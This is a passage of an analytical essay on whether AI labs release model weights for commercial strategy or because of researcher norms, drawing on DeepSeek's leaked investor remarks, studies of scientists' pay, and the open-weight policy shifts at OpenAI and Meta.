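If strategy drives release, a lab's policy should change with its market position, though not necessarily in one direction. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a developer that sells the use of its model to a company building an application, knowing that a rival model will arrive later. Publishing more information and tools makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but some of that material also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The company also gains experience with the first model, which gives it a reason to stay.

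In the November 2026 version, the developer has three strategies. If experience makes little difference, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. If experience matters more, the developer withholds some material to keep the customer from switching. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it. The developer can then publish more than in the second case, though not everything.

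A lab could therefore close and later reopen without any researcher changing their mind. Xu and colleagues assume that firms maximise profit, so their results show what the strategy explanation predicts, not whether it is true. They also assume that the developer can charge for every use of its model, however open it is. But when a lab publishes its weights, other companies can host the same model and charge less.

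### When an outside host can undercut the lab

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, addressed this problem at a four-hour meeting with investors around May 2026. A leaked transcript circulated in late July. The copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial website, carries a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round. This suggests that the meeting took place, but some numbers in the transcript may still be wrong.

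According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. Suppose a server costs $100,000. It then brings in $10,000 a month, or $600,000 if it lasts five years, which is six times what it cost. (Liang calls this a sixfold profit. After subtracting the cost of the server it is fivefold, before electricity and staff.)

Another company can download the same weights and offer the same service. A less efficient host that needs $400,000 of hardware to handle the same traffic can match DeepSeek's price and still make money, but it will take 40 months to recover its investment. A host that needs $2 million of hardware, twenty times DeepSeek's cost, loses heavily at that price. If DeepSeek instead charged a hundred times its own cost, the same traffic would bring in $10 million, and the second host could charge half as much and still earn $5 million.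 Liang uses the same hundredfold margin and twentyfold cost difference to explain when releasing weights would hurt DeepSeek's business.

Releasing a model's weights costs a lab hosting revenue only if someone else can serve the model for less than the lab charges. Liang told investors that outside hosts cannot get their costs low enough to undercut DeepSeek's current prices. The only comparison in the transcript is an estimate that the costs of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are "several times" higher. If that means four times, they could still make a slow profit. The margin is also thinner on Huawei chips, which Liang expects to last three years at most, so a ten-month payback returns only 3.6 times the cost of the hardware.

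DeepSeek had published a similar figure in February 2025, when it put the daily income from its R1 model's API at $562,027, ChinaTalk reports. It gave a profit margin of 545%, meaning revenue was nearly six and a half times cost. The figures agree, but both come from DeepSeek, and neither shows what it costs anyone else to run the model. The price that outside hosts charge for the same weights is a better test. If several of them charged less than DeepSeek for many months, Liang's claim would be hard to maintain. A brief discount would prove little, since a host may sell at a loss to win customers.

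Even if the claim is correct, openness can still reduce DeepSeek's revenue. Liang also said that demand barely responds to price at this level, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. DeepSeek could try that if its weights were closed, but with open weights, a higher price risks attracting outside hosts that would undercut it. Liang attributes the low price to restraint and to what the staff want, but the threat of being undercut could produce the same price.

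### Comparing six firms

If strategy drives release, firms that sell something other than the model should publish more than firms that live by selling access to it.

| Firm | What it mainly sells | Weights it publishes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Among the largest open models from outside China |
| IBM | Consulting and business software | Granite | 30 billion parameters or fewer |
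| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and hosted access to Gemini | Gemma, but not Gemini | Small enough to run on local hardware |
| Mistral | Hosted access and services for businesses | Large 4 | 1 trillion parameters |
| Thinking Machines | Customising models for clients | Inkling | Among the largest open models from outside China |
| Anthropic | Hosted access to Claude | None | Not applicable |

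Nvidia and IBM fit the firm-strategy explanation well. RedMonk points out that a client who relies on Granite is more closely tied to IBM than one who relies on another company's model, so rivals share less of the benefit. Granite's size suits this purpose because many of IBM's clients want to run a model for a specific task on their own machines.

Google releases the weights of its smaller family of models and withholds those of the stronger family that earns it money. That choice fits a commercial strategy, but researchers worried about misuse might make the same one, since the stronger models are also more dangerous.

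Anthropic's motives are ambiguous in the same way. It sells access to its models and says its main concern about open weights is the lack of guardrails, so its business and its stated convictions both favour withholding weights. RedMonk sees a commercial incentive but also "deep conviction". The best evidence for conviction is Anthropic's decision not to make its Mythos model generally available, even through hosted access, because of what attackers might do with it. Anthropic gave up revenue from possible customers, which it would not have needed to do just to protect its business from competitors.

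Mistral and Thinking Machines are harder to explain by strategy, because both publish models their businesses depend on. Mistral may be releasing weights to catch up with larger rivals, and Thinking Machines may earn more from adapting models than it could from selling access to them. *Open Weight Durability* favors the Thinking Machines approach but questions whether anyone has shown it can be profitable. If it proves unprofitable, the release was either a strategic mistake or made for reasons other than strategy.

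Release lags add little to this comparison, because RedMonk, an analyst firm, gives typical figures for Chinese and American models, with no breakdown for most of these firms. RedMonk also reports that 51% of the 96 models it is currently tracking were "open in some fashion". It does not explain how it calculated the typical lags or chose the models, so the 51% describes only those models and is not an estimate for the whole market. RedMonk discloses that Google and IBM are among its customers.

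Even with better data, a match between firms' business models and their release policies would not settle whether strategy drives release, because people who believe in openness may set up companies that can afford it. A founder who wants to publish weights has good reason to build a business on customising models, and in that case the founder's belief in openness shaped the strategy.

### What would count against the strategy explanation

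Loose versions of the strategy explanation are open to the objection that someone can find a commercial motive for any release. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) proposes the term "strategic market openness" for approaches in which openness serves a firm's "capitalist or non-capitalist goals". It is hard to think of a release that this definition would exclude.

The five mechanisms described above are narrower, and each one predicts something different.

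| Expected return | What the firm should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of a complement | Publish less if it leaves the complementary business | It keeps publishing as before |
| Catching up | Withhold its strongest model once it leads | It leads and still publishes |
| Setting a standard | Publish early, on terms that let others build freely | It publishes late, or after a rival's standard has won |
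| Outside improvements | Use what outsiders produce | It keeps publishing although little comes back |
| Regulatory goodwill | Respond when exemptions change | Its releases stay the same |

A defender of the strategy explanation who switches to another row after each failed prediction can no longer claim to explain anything. But one unprofitable release does not refute the explanation, since firms make mistakes and may take a year or two to correct them. The explanation would be damaged if a lab kept publishing its best weights after the expected return had clearly failed to appear, then stopped when its researchers changed but its business had not.

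DeepSeek may provide a test of whether strategy drives release. Liang told investors that even its strongest models would probably be open, because he saw no necessary benefit in closing them. *Open Weight Durability* predicts that a Chinese lab would close its models once it was ahead. DeepSeek is not ahead now, so its current releases fit both views. If it took the lead and kept releasing weights while outside hosts took its paying customers, neither the need to catch up nor its current pricing could explain the decision.

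## The case that norms act through hiring

According to the third explanation, a lab that loses customers by releasing weights may still be acting in its own interest, because closing its models could drive away researchers, and replacing them would cost more than losing the customers. Openness makes these researchers cheaper to hire and keep, so the firm has a financial reason to weigh their norm even if nobody in management shares it.

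Under this explanation, releasing weights pays when:

lost revenue < gain in recruitment + gain in retention + outside help

The recruitment gain is what the lab saves by attracting people who would otherwise have asked for more money or gone elsewhere. The retention gain is the same saving on current employees. Outside help means improvements other developers make to a released model, which do not depend on what the lab's own researchers believe.

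Researcher norms change the decision only when the lost revenue is larger than the value of outside help but smaller than all the gains from release combined. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, each of whom would accept $300,000 a year less to work somewhere that releases its models. Releasing then saves the lab $60 million a year in pay. Suppose outside help is worth another $10 million. If releasing weights costs $5 million in sales, the lab would do it for the outside help alone. If it costs $40 million, the lab would do it only because of its researchers. If it costs $100 million, the lab is better off keeping its models closed and paying researchers more.

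Releasing weights saves a lab more on staff as it hires more researchers, but it also loses the lab more revenue as it gains customers. A lab whose sales grow faster than its research staff will eventually make more money by closing its models. The strategy explanation predicts much the same thing, so a successful lab closing its models does not help show which explanation is right.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

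The best-known evidence that scientists will trade pay for openness is the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). *Scientific workforce* (Williams 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains its model and results. Stern considered two reasons a firm might let its scientists take part in open science. The scientists may enjoy it, in which case they should accept lower pay. It may also make them more productive, in which case they may be able to bargain for higher pay.

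In the model, a scientist of ability γ earns:

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

S is 1 at a firm that adopts open science and 0 at a firm that does not. β₀ is basic productivity, βₛ is the extra productivity from open science, and φ is the share of that extra productivity the scientist wins in bargaining. αₛ is the strength of the scientist's taste for open science. The open firm pays less if αₛ is larger than φβₛ.

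Adopting open science also costs the firm a fixed amount, δ. After subtracting pay from output, openness is profitable when γ[(1 − φ)βₛ + αₛ] > δ. The firm gains its share of the extra productivity plus the pay scientists will give up to satisfy their taste for open science, and both gains are larger for more capable scientists. Replacing δ with the revenue lost by releasing weights gives something close to the hiring condition. One difference is that the lost revenue isn't fixed, since a more capable team also builds a model that would have sold for more.

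Stern compared different job offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries across firms would be misleading, because the best scientists may get offers that are both more open and better paid. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading medical centre or university, and collected 164 job offers from 66 people who had more than one. For each offer, he recorded the starting salary, whether the employer allowed publication and how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the scientist could continue existing projects.

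Among offers to the same person, those from science-oriented employers paid an estimated 17% less (−0.19 in log salary). The discount disappeared when Stern did not account for who received each offer, as one would expect if differences in ability were hiding it. The results were similar when he left out academic jobs.

The discount is substantial, but the sample was small, and the biologists were weighing permission to publish papers, not an employer's willingness to give away its main product. Williams also notes that the study cannot rule out that scientists accept lower pay now because publications will bring them better offers later. If so, an employer that saves money on them today may soon have to match those offers.

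Later surveys found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industrial jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Many placed little value on publishing, and some regarded it as a burden. A firm can therefore keep its results secret quite cheaply if it hires people who don't mind. But more able scientists tended to care more about publishing, and Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. The published version, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), covered more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering and again found that some were unwilling to give up publishing.

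Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science*, found that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary than those who preferred academia. A company's researchers may therefore hold the sharing norm less strongly than the academics who taught them.

### What AI researchers have accepted

Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) combined publication records with US Census employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more.

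Many AI researchers have evidently accepted less openness along with more money. These figures don't show how much extra pay researchers would have wanted for the loss of openness alone, because companies also offer computing power and colleagues that universities often can't match. A closer equivalent of Stern's study would compare offers that the same researcher received from an open-weight lab and a closed one.

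Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, very highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that top scientists insist on openness, unless their new employers let them keep publishing.

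Publishing also helps researchers get those jobs. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move within academia. To separate the effect of a paper from its author's ability, they compared people whose papers a leading conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance substantially increased moves to top firms over the next one to three years, especially among students and postdocs. A lab that allows publication can attract ambitious people this way, but rivals can also use their papers to identify whom to recruit.

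A lab may be able to keep researchers who mainly want credit for their ideas by letting them publish papers. It usually gives up much less that way than by releasing its best model. Researchers who want other people to use and build on their work have more reason to care whether the weights are released.

### Recruiting with openness at OpenAI and Facebook

The clearest statement of the hiring argument from inside a lab is a 2 January 2016 email from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director of OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, had written to Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, and linked to a blog post on the subject. Musk forwarded the message. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court case *Musk v. Altman*.

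Sutskever summarised the blog post's worry that openness could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he called sharing everything "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI later quoted Sutskever's email to argue that Musk had understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing advanced AI.

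The email is good evidence that one of OpenAI's leaders saw openness as a way to recruit people and expected its value to be temporary. It is weaker evidence about the recruits themselves, since Sutskever gave no examples of anyone who had joined because of openness. His own case is ambiguous. In a 2023 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), Musk said that he and Hassabis had competed hard for Sutskever in 2015, and that Sutskever "went back and forth" before choosing OpenAI, which Musk then envisioned as an open-source non-profit. Openness may have helped to persuade Sutskever, but he evidently did not want OpenAI to keep it as a principle forever.

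Yann LeCun's terms for founding Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 are a less certain example. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a professor at New York University, told the NYU Center for Data Science soon after Facebook appointed him that he had refused to leave either the university or New York, and that Mark Zuckerberg had accepted this. His public announcement, reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), also said that he would remain a part-time professor.

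In the NYU interview, LeCun did not mention a right to publish. *Neuron Makers*, an unsigned online book, lists open publication as a third term of the agreement. This is plausible, because a professor who still supervised students could hardly work for a lab that kept all its research secret. But an unsigned book is weak evidence of what LeCun and Zuckerberg agreed. Even if Facebook did promise to publish research, that would not have committed it to giving away the weights of a flagship commercial model.

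### What Liang Wenfeng said about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the fullest case of a founder connecting openness with staff. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was already making part of this argument in a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, when the company's money still came entirely from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Asked how DeepSeek could protect itself from competitors if it gave its innovations away, Liang answered that secrecy protects a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that accumulated know-how and could keep innovating.

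Liang said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that technical people felt a great sense of accomplishment when others followed their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", but added that it earned the company respect and made it attractive, so he gave a cultural motive and a hiring motive together. But when the interviewer asked directly how DeepSeek would remain the first choice for talented people, Liang said that the best people want to work on the hardest problems, and did not mention openness.

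By the investor meeting of 2026, Liang had connected openness more closely with holding the company together. According to the leaked transcript, he said that DeepSeek's vision itself required open source and that he could not organise people without that vision. He contrasted this with another company, whose name the transcript masks, that seemed to release models reluctantly. He described open source as a concession that made employees happy, gave them a sense of achievement and bound them together. (36Kr's English version of the transcript mistakenly refers to a "decision not to open source".)

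Liang then told investors that keeping the team stable was DeepSeek's greatest, and perhaps only, core interest. He was sure that the company would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, if nobody left. Money and other resources, he said, were easier to obtain. He said that DeepSeek had always lost fewer people than its competitors, but he still considered departures its biggest risk.

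Together, these remarks come close to the hiring explanation. DeepSeek most needs its staff to stay, and openness helps keep them. But Liang credited share options with recently reducing the risk of departures. DeepSeek had just raised outside money for the first time, and employees had received valuable options. He thought that if the most important and longest-serving people stayed, others would stay too, even with fewer options and lower pay, because they had not come only for money.

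DeepSeek is also unusual in ways other than its openness. Liang attributed much of the company's cohesion to the goal of AGI. ChinaTalk reports that he also said researchers rarely work overtime and that assigned tasks should take up no more than half their working time, leaving the rest for their own projects. Stern's study found that jobs with good colleagues and a free choice of projects also tended to pay less, so these conditions might keep DeepSeek's turnover low even if its models were closed.

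Liang's claim that openness does not hurt revenue at DeepSeek's prices is another problem for the hiring explanation. If that is right, the lost revenue in the hiring condition is close to zero, and almost any benefit would justify releasing weights, even if no researcher would leave over closed ones. The hiring explanation is more useful if the lost revenue includes what DeepSeek might earn by closing its weights and charging more. Retaining researchers could then be what makes it worth giving up that money, but Liang did not estimate the extra revenue or the value of retention.

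Liang was also speaking to investors, who wanted to hear that free models would not reduce their returns and that key people would stay, so he had reason to stress both. This is less of a concern because he made similar points about accomplishment and the value of the team in the 2024 interview, when he was not raising money. Some doubt remains, since a founder who wants to recruit researchers also has reason to praise openness in public.

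### Whether researchers leave when a lab closes

If openness keeps researchers at a lab, some should leave when that openness ends. LeCun is the most prominent possible example. Fortune (2025) cited a November report that he planned to leave Meta (formerly Facebook) and start his own company. According to his later account of the decision, described in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta had drawn its research lab into the short-term goals of the teams building its Llama models, and there was talk of restricting publications.

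By LeCun's own account, the possible restrictions on publishing contributed to his departure, but his laboratory's purpose had also changed. He also believed that large language models could not lead to human-level intelligence, and wanted to pursue another approach. He might have left even if Meta had published everything. His complaint, as French Tech Journal reports it, concerned publications, so his departure is weak evidence of how many researchers would leave over restrictions on releasing model weights.

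The best-known departures from OpenAI fit the hiring explanation even less well. In 2020 and 2021, a group of its senior researchers left and founded Anthropic, which has never published the weights of its Claude models, so a desire for open weights does not explain their departure. Anthropic has still hired enough able people to build some of the strongest models in the world, which means a lab can recruit top scientists while keeping its weights private. Sauermann and Roach's warning that such scientists will avoid secretive firms may still hold for firms that publish no research at all.

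Anthropic may recruit some people because of its caution. Researchers who think powerful weights are dangerous have reason to prefer a lab that withholds them, just as supporters of openness have reason to prefer a lab that releases them. Hiring can therefore favour either policy, depending on the views of the people a lab most wants, and the lab has some choice over who those people are.

A lack of departures would not prove that researchers are indifferent to openness. Supporters of openness may never join a closed lab. Others may stay because the lab becomes closed gradually, because they would lose shares that have not yet vested, or because the lab raises their pay. In the last case, the lab spends more to keep them, as the hiring explanation predicts, but outsiders see only that nobody left. A good test would look at pay and recruitment as well as resignations, and check whether people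 who left went to more open labs.

### Whether money can replace openness

The pay packages of 2025 suggest that the pay researchers would trade for openness is small compared with what the richest labs can afford. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta that summer.

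At the time, Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI kept those of its leading models private. If OpenAI's researchers had cared a lot about open weights, Meta should have been able to recruit them at a discount, but it offered them very large sums. This counts against the hiring explanation but doesn't rule it out. People who had chosen to work at OpenAI probably cared less about open weights than the average researcher. They may also have wanted extra money to join a lab whose models were behind, or have doubted that Meta would keep releasing its weights.

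Stern's 20% discount offers little guidance at this level of pay. He measured salaries on a logarithmic scale, so his estimate expresses the value of openness as a percentage of salary. At that rate, a researcher offered a $100 million package would give up around $20 million to be allowed to publish. If openness is instead worth a fixed sum to each researcher, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year, it would be almost irrelevant next to a package of that size. Stern studied biologists at the start of their careers, so we can't tell from his data which is closer to the truth for the most sought-after AI researchers.

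Liang said at the investor meeting that even with American salaries of $100 million, pay was a small part of a lab's costs compared with computing power. If so, saving 20% on salaries would rarely persuade a rich lab to give away a valuable model. Openness should matter more in hiring for labs that cannot match the highest offers, such as non-profits and young companies. It may also matter more for the many researchers who never receive a nine-figure offer.

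Keeping an experienced team together may also be worth far more than the team's salaries. If several key people leave while a new model is being developed, the lab can lose months and underuse expensive computers. This is the strongest part of the hiring explanation, and it matches Liang's emphasis on stability. But the same reasoning also justifies large payments to a few key people, and DeepSeek's options appear to serve that purpose.

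Liang also expects AI talent to become easier to find. He says the shortage has already eased and that such shortages usually end within two or three years, according to the translation of the meeting published by the newsletter The Low Down. If he is right, openness will lose much of its value for recruitment, though it could still help retain people who have learned to work together.

### Telling a founder's conviction from staff norms

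DeepSeek's choices may reflect what Liang believes more than what his employees would tolerate. The Low Down reports that DeepSeek raised RMB50 billion in its first outside funding round and that Liang supplied 40% of it himself. A Reuters report in The Standard put the company's valuation at about $52 billion. A founder with that much of his own money in the company can follow a conviction that ordinary investors might resist. ChinaTalk regards the size of his investment as a reason to take his convictions seriously.

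Liang presents himself as less powerful than this suggests. He told investors that he seeks consensus before acting and has very limited ability to steer it. As an example of staff disagreeing with a decision, he said the team was unhappy when DeepSeek set a high price for a model because it feared too much demand. When Liang later cut the price to a quarter, many employees cheered in the company's group chat.

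The episode suggests that DeepSeek's staff care about making its models widely available, and that Liang notices when they are unhappy. It doesn't show that they forced him to cut the price. He may have intended to do so as soon as DeepSeek could handle more users, and nobody in his account threatened to leave. The episode also concerned the price of hosted access. A similar disagreement over weights would have been much more revealing, but Liang didn't describe one.

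His hiring may explain the absence of such disagreements. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek hired for passion and curiosity, and that many of its people cared more about research than money. He told investors that the company's first few dozen employees would not have joined if they had been thinking about getting rich. People selected this way will usually agree with the founder who chose them. This makes the policy harder to reverse, because he has filled the company with people who expect it to continue.

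If Liang would release weights even if no employee cared, his own norm is driving the decision directly. That could reasonably count as a researcher norm, since he reads papers and writes code alongside his staff. If he would rather close the models but fears losing people, the norm is acting through hiring. DeepSeek's record cannot show which is true while Liang and his staff both want openness and he believes the company loses little by it. We would learn more if one side changed, for example if a new chief executive with no attachment to openness took over with the same team and customers.

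## What happened when OpenAI and Meta changed course

A founder who believes in openness may build a business that openness doesn't hurt, so comparing different firms cannot fully separate norms from strategy. Comparing one firm before and after it changes its policy works better, because much else about the firm stays the same. OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main language models in 2020, then published the weights of two new models in 2025. Meta opened its Llama models in 2023, launched their successor without publishing its weights in April 2026, and published the weights of an updated version that October.

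If researcher norms drive release decisions, a company's researchers or their views should change before its policy does. If firm strategy drives those decisions, the company's commercial position should change first. Both companies have also cited safety. If safety is the driver, policy should follow the danger they see in their models, regardless of who works there or what rivals are doing.

### OpenAI's founding promise and GPT-3

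OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab. In its founding announcement, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world, but it did not mention model weights. Within a month, Sutskever told Musk in an email that he expected the lab to become less open. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI officially adopted a milder version of this view, predicting that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing.

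In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment, with a cap on investors' returns, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. OpenAI said it needed far more computing power and planned to help pay for it by licensing some of its technology. It still published the full weights of GPT-2 that November, so taking investors' money did not immediately end publication, at least for a model that nobody was paying for.

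In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, its first commercial product, through an API and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. It said that selling access would help pay for research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that it could cut off anyone who misused a hosted model. The model's size explains why an API was useful but not why OpenAI withheld the weights, since publishing them would not have left people who couldn't run them any worse off. The other two reasons, money and misuse, favoured hosted access. In September OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. This suggests that money mattered a great deal, because an exclusive licence protects a partner from competitors and was not needed to prevent misuse.

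Staff turnover cannot explain the change. Mostly the same researchers worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those who later founded Anthropic left after the API launched. The debate over GPT-2 had made many people in the field think harder about misuse, so the researchers' views may have changed, which could explain why they accepted a closed model. But OpenAI also had a new need for revenue and, for the first time, a product to sell.

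OpenAI continued to publish some model weights. In September 2022, it released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, under the permissive MIT licence. Whisper was both less valuable and less dangerous than the GPT models, so its release is consistent with decisions based on either strategy or safety. But it shows that OpenAI's researchers had not turned against publishing weights in general.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI withheld even the model's size and design, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, by then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that its earlier openness had been a mistake. He also said that competition was at the time a more important reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected that to change. He was speaking only for himself, and about technical details rather than weights. But he was known for worrying about dangerous AI, which makes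 it more significant that he put competition first.

### OpenAI's return to open weights after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI was selling. Eleven days later, in a Reddit Q&A, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would consider publishing weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there agreed and it was not the highest priority. Altman was evidently considering a new policy before his staff had reached a consensus on it.

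OpenAI announced on 31 March that it would release an open-weight model. It postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, including a worst-case fine-tuning test. On 5 August, 197 days after R1 appeared, it published gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI said the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of its cheaper hosted models. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, but did not release its weights.

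OpenAI said that open weights would let customers run and adapt models on their own computers, help organisations that could not afford hosted models, and spread AI made in the United States. Later that month, Altman told CNBC more directly that if OpenAI had not acted, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this had weighed heavily in the decision, though it was not the only factor. His statement is better evidence than the timing alone, because many things happened in early 2025 and he singled out this one.

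OpenAI's staff had changed too. Sutskever and several leading safety researchers left in 2024, and those who remained may have been less worried about releasing weights. But OpenAI announced no open-weight language model in the eight months between Sutskever's departure and DeepSeek's R1. The departures may have made OpenAI's release easier, but DeepSeek's success appears to have prompted it.

It is harder to rule out that OpenAI changed its assessment of the danger. gpt-oss was far more capable than GPT-3, so OpenAI cannot have been applying a fixed limit on how powerful a public model could be, though it could have been judging how much danger each release would add. Once anyone could download R1, releasing another model of similar ability added less danger, much as Connor Leahy had argued for EleutherAI in 2021. This argument is reasonable, but a rival's release also reduces what a lab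 can earn by keeping a similar model closed. DeepSeek therefore gave OpenAI a commercial reason and a safety reason to change course in the same week. The July delay shows that testing affected when OpenAI published, but we don't know whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

### How Llama became open

Meta announced LLaMA, its first widely used large language model, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the online forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta asked websites to remove them but could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

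GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* recounts how the company had come to share the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT was getting all the attention and Meta felt left behind, so LeCun proposed making the model open. Meta's lawyers warned that this could cause trouble with regulators, who might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries using it. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, in part because he wanted to attract talent, publicity and investors. If this second-hand account is right, a researcher proposed openness out of conviction, and a rival's success made the chief executive willing to accept it. His wish to attract talent also fits the hiring explanation.

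The leak made LLaMA's research-only restriction almost meaningless, but Meta could still have guarded Llama 2 more tightly. Instead, in July 2023, it made the weights free for both research and commercial use. Zuckerberg wrote that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. That condition kept the largest rivals from freely taking the model, and a scientific norm of sharing would not include it.

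The leak may still have influenced the decision by showing Meta what happened when its weights were public. Within weeks, outside developers had LLaMA running on laptops and had trained it to follow instructions. Meta learned that openness could win it a following among developers, and it saw no disaster that would have ruled out a wider release.

### Zuckerberg's two conditions

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024) called it the first open-source model at the frontier. Zuckerberg's argument was largely commercial. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build on phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also expected outside developers to improve the tools around Llama. Earlier that year he had told investors that openness helped Meta recruit, because people wanted to work on systems that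 many others would use.

Zuckerberg also said that because Meta did not sell access to its models, "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". By the same reasoning, Meta would have more to lose from releasing its models if it began selling access. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* later contrasted his statement about revenue with his change of tone. He had also set a safety condition, saying on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible.

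Meta is an unusually good test because its chief executive had said in advance what might make it close its models. By April 2026 the company had both a model it wanted to sell and a safety assessment that found serious risks, and the commercial condition appears to have come first.

### Meta's turn towards closed models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed developers. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer, and put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast interview with Wang, presents his hiring as a rescue plan for a company that was falling behind.

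By July a small group of the new lab's leaders, including Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and developing a closed one instead, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). A Meta spokesperson said the company's position on open source had not changed. Later that month, Zuckerberg published a more guarded letter on superintelligence, his term for AI that surpasses people. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but he expected new safety problems and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

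In December 2025 two news organisations described Meta's plans for a new model codenamed Avocado. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta might keep the model closed to sell access. CNBC's sources, in a report republished as Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), said that the failure of Llama 4 was a significant cause of Zuckerberg's change of direction and that some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek's R1 had used parts of Llama's design.

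DeepSeek's success gave Meta a reason to close its models and OpenAI a reason to open some. The companies' commercial positions explain this better than a change in what AI researchers generally believed about sharing, which could not easily have pushed the two in opposite directions. OpenAI had no current open-weight language model to offer developers who wanted one, while Meta had published several and had just watched a competitor benefit.

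Meta continued to use other companies' open models. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* cites Bloomberg's report that the team was training Avocado using Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. This made commercial sense if the aim was to catch up, but it fits poorly with a sense of obligation to give back what one takes from a community.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar spending on AI. Meta used the model in its assistant and offered a private preview of an API. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described this as preparation to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. It also reported concern among developers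 who had built projects on Llama.

Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta intended to offer open versions of the model family eventually, after holding back some parts and checking that a release would not add new safety risks. Some of the largest models would stay proprietary.

### Was Muse Spark too dangerous to release?

Wang later gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* reports that Meta withheld the weights because it could not safely contain these risks in an open release.

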